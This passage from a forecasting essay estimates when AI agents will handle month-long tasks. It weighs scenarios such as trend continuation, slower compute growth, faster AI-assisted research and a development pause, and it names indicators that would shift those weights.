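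For the wait from 16 hours to one working month at 50% success, the trend since 2023 gives 443 days from 8 May 2026.

Money is the main input behind that trend. *Measuring the AI Economy* (Korinek and McKelvey, 2026) estimates that American spending on AI compute grew by over 140% a year in 2024 and 2025, while raw computing capacity grew by over 200%. Taken at face value, these figures mean that spending grew 2.4-fold and capacity threefold each year, so spending accounts for about 80% of the doublings in capacity.

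Developers have already committed much of the next year's spending. Anthropic has contracts for $69.8 billion in the twelve months after September 2026. If its compute spending keeps growing fourfold a year, it will spend roughly $100 billion in that period, about 70% of which is already under contract.

The third step is to list what might change and give each possibility a weight. The weights below are illustrative. The wait if inputs grow more slowly is based on the rule that halving compute growth halves the growth of time horizons.

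| Scenario | Wait | Date | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| The trend continues | 443 days | July 2027 | 50% |
| Input growth halves | 886 days | October 2028 | 20% |
| Research runs 1.5 times faster | 295 days | February 2027 | 20% |
| Developers pause for a year | 808 days | July 2028 | 10% |

The mean wait is 0.5 × 443 + 0.2 × 886 + 0.2 × 295 + 0.1 × 808, or about 540 days, which ends in late October 2027. The mean is higher than the median of 443 days because a slowdown can add far more days than a speed-up can remove.

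This forecast uses a speed-up of 1.5, lower than METR's estimate for Anthropic, because that estimate covers one company and mostly tasks that are easy to check. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes a sceptic who said METR's report "is missing too much" after Anthropic's redactions. Using 2 instead of 1.5 would lower the mean by only 15 days. The pause needs its own weight because some forecasts leave it out. The AI Futures Project, for example, assumes development goes as fast as is technically feasible.

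Reasonable people will weigh the drivers differently. After METR's report, all the AI Futures forecasters expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, while thezvi put the chance of that below 50%. The next table shows how different weights change the wait for a working-month horizon.

| Trend | Slower inputs | Faster research | Pause | Mean wait | Median wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20% | 20% | 10% | 538 days | 443 days |
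| 40% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 583 days | 443 days |
| 30% | 10% | 55% | 5% | 424 days | 295 days |
| 30% | 40% | 10% | 20% | 678 days | 808 days |

Moving ten percentage points of probability from the trend to slower inputs adds 44 days to the mean wait, while moving them to faster research subtracts only 15. The median stays the same until the probability of faster research, or the combined probability of slower inputs and the pause, passes 50%. It then jumps by months because the forecast allows only four possible waits. In reality, the scenarios can combine. If input growth halved while AI made research 1.5 times as fast, the wait would be about 590 days.

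The fourth step depends on the task. METR's tasks are mostly software work that a computer can check, and developers have trained heavily on such work, so the trend already reflects a good deal of targeted training. A similar programming task therefore needs no adjustment. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* treats software tasks that are easy and cheap to check as a separate class, and singles out those that need few new ideas.

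AI would take longer to master month-long research inside an AI company. In Naam's comparison, OpenAI's agents trailed the benchmark trend by a factor of 33 at 80% success, or by a factor of 3.3 if the company's experts work ten times as fast as METR's typical programmer. If similar gaps apply at 50% success, they add about 225 to 660 days at the 131-day doubling time.

The last step is to widen the range with METR's interval for the doubling time, which is 107 to 161 days. Using the low end for the fastest scenario and the high end for the slowest gives a range of 241 to 1,090 days, or January 2027 to May 2029.

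Even that may be too narrow, because the method itself can be wrong. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) put full automation of coding three to five years later than the project's previous model, largely because of lower estimates of how far AI would speed up research before that point. According to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder then moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 within about three months. In August, Halstead allowed for such errors by lowering the model's probability of an automated coder from 70% to 60% by January 2030, and from nearly 90% to 80% by January 2035.

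### Why the weights depend on distance

The scenario in which input growth halves assumes it halves immediately. If existing orders sustain the old growth rate for a year, only the last 78 of the 443 days take twice as long, and the wait is 521 days instead of 886. With the original weights, the mean wait falls from 538 days to 465.

The same delayed slowdown matters much more for a distant target. Ten doublings from 16 hours lead to tasks that take a person about eight working years. Reaching that horizon takes 1,308 days on the trend, but 2,251 days if input growth halves after the first year. The slowdown therefore delays the eight-year horizon by more than two and a half years, compared with less than three months for the working-month horizon.

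A slowdown is also more likely in later years, because developers have committed less money to them. If its fourfold trend continued, Anthropic would need about $400 billion for compute in the year from October 2027, but its contracts from then until the end of 2030 average $116 billion a year. The company can sign more contracts, but investors or customers still have to provide the money.

A forecast for next year should therefore rely mostly on the trend, while a five-year forecast should give more weight to a model of inputs. Discussing its own forecasts, the AI Futures Project agrees that growth in compute and human labour is slower the further ahead it projects. Growth is therefore slower in the scenarios where a milestone arrives late, which pushes the late end of the range even later.

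### What would change the weights?

Capital expenditure plans are among the earliest signs of a change in inputs, because companies announce them before building the data centres. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned 77% growth for 2026. If they repeated that growth in 2027, their total would reach about $1.28 trillion. If they grew half as fast on a logarithmic scale, or 33%, it would reach about $960 billion. Plans near the lower figure would favour the slower-inputs scenario, although some of this money pays for serving customers rather than research. Figures on how developers divide their chips between the two would help to separate this spending.

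Results on tasks that developers haven't trained for would show whether step four needs a larger adjustment. If new models began to learn from experience in Earthborne Rangers, the board game in EBR-bench, general capability would look more important and targeting less so. Such a test loses its value once developers start training on similar games.

Evidence for faster research could come from how often AI agents succeed at developers' own tasks, especially at the 80% success level, where progress has been slow. METR has also proposed a measure called the expenditure horizon. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes it as the budget at which AI and people achieve the same improvement, below which AI is cheaper.

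METR tried the measure on a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. METR's very uncertain estimate is that people spent about $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed. The expenditure horizons of six AI models ranged from zero to $3,300. The two best, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, made training about 1% and 1.5% faster. Much higher expenditure horizons for newer models would be a reason to give the faster-research scenario more weight.

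The signs of a pause to watch for are new laws, longer waiting periods and limits on research compute that outsiders can verify. A public promise to slow down deserves less weight than any of these.

It helps to choose the signs in advance, because people can explain away almost any result afterwards. Earlier in 2026, Todd suggested watching whether Claude Mythos Preview would reach a time horizon of six hours at 80% success. On Naam's reading of METR's chart, it reached about four hours, a little over half a doubling short.

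A forecaster can also decide beforehand how much each result should change the weights. Suppose that capital expenditure plans near $960 billion would be twice as likely if input growth were halving as in any other scenario. A forecaster who saw such plans would raise the weight on slower inputs from 20% to 33% and lower the other three weights in proportion. The mean wait for a working-month horizon would rise from 538 days to 596, and the median would stay at 443.
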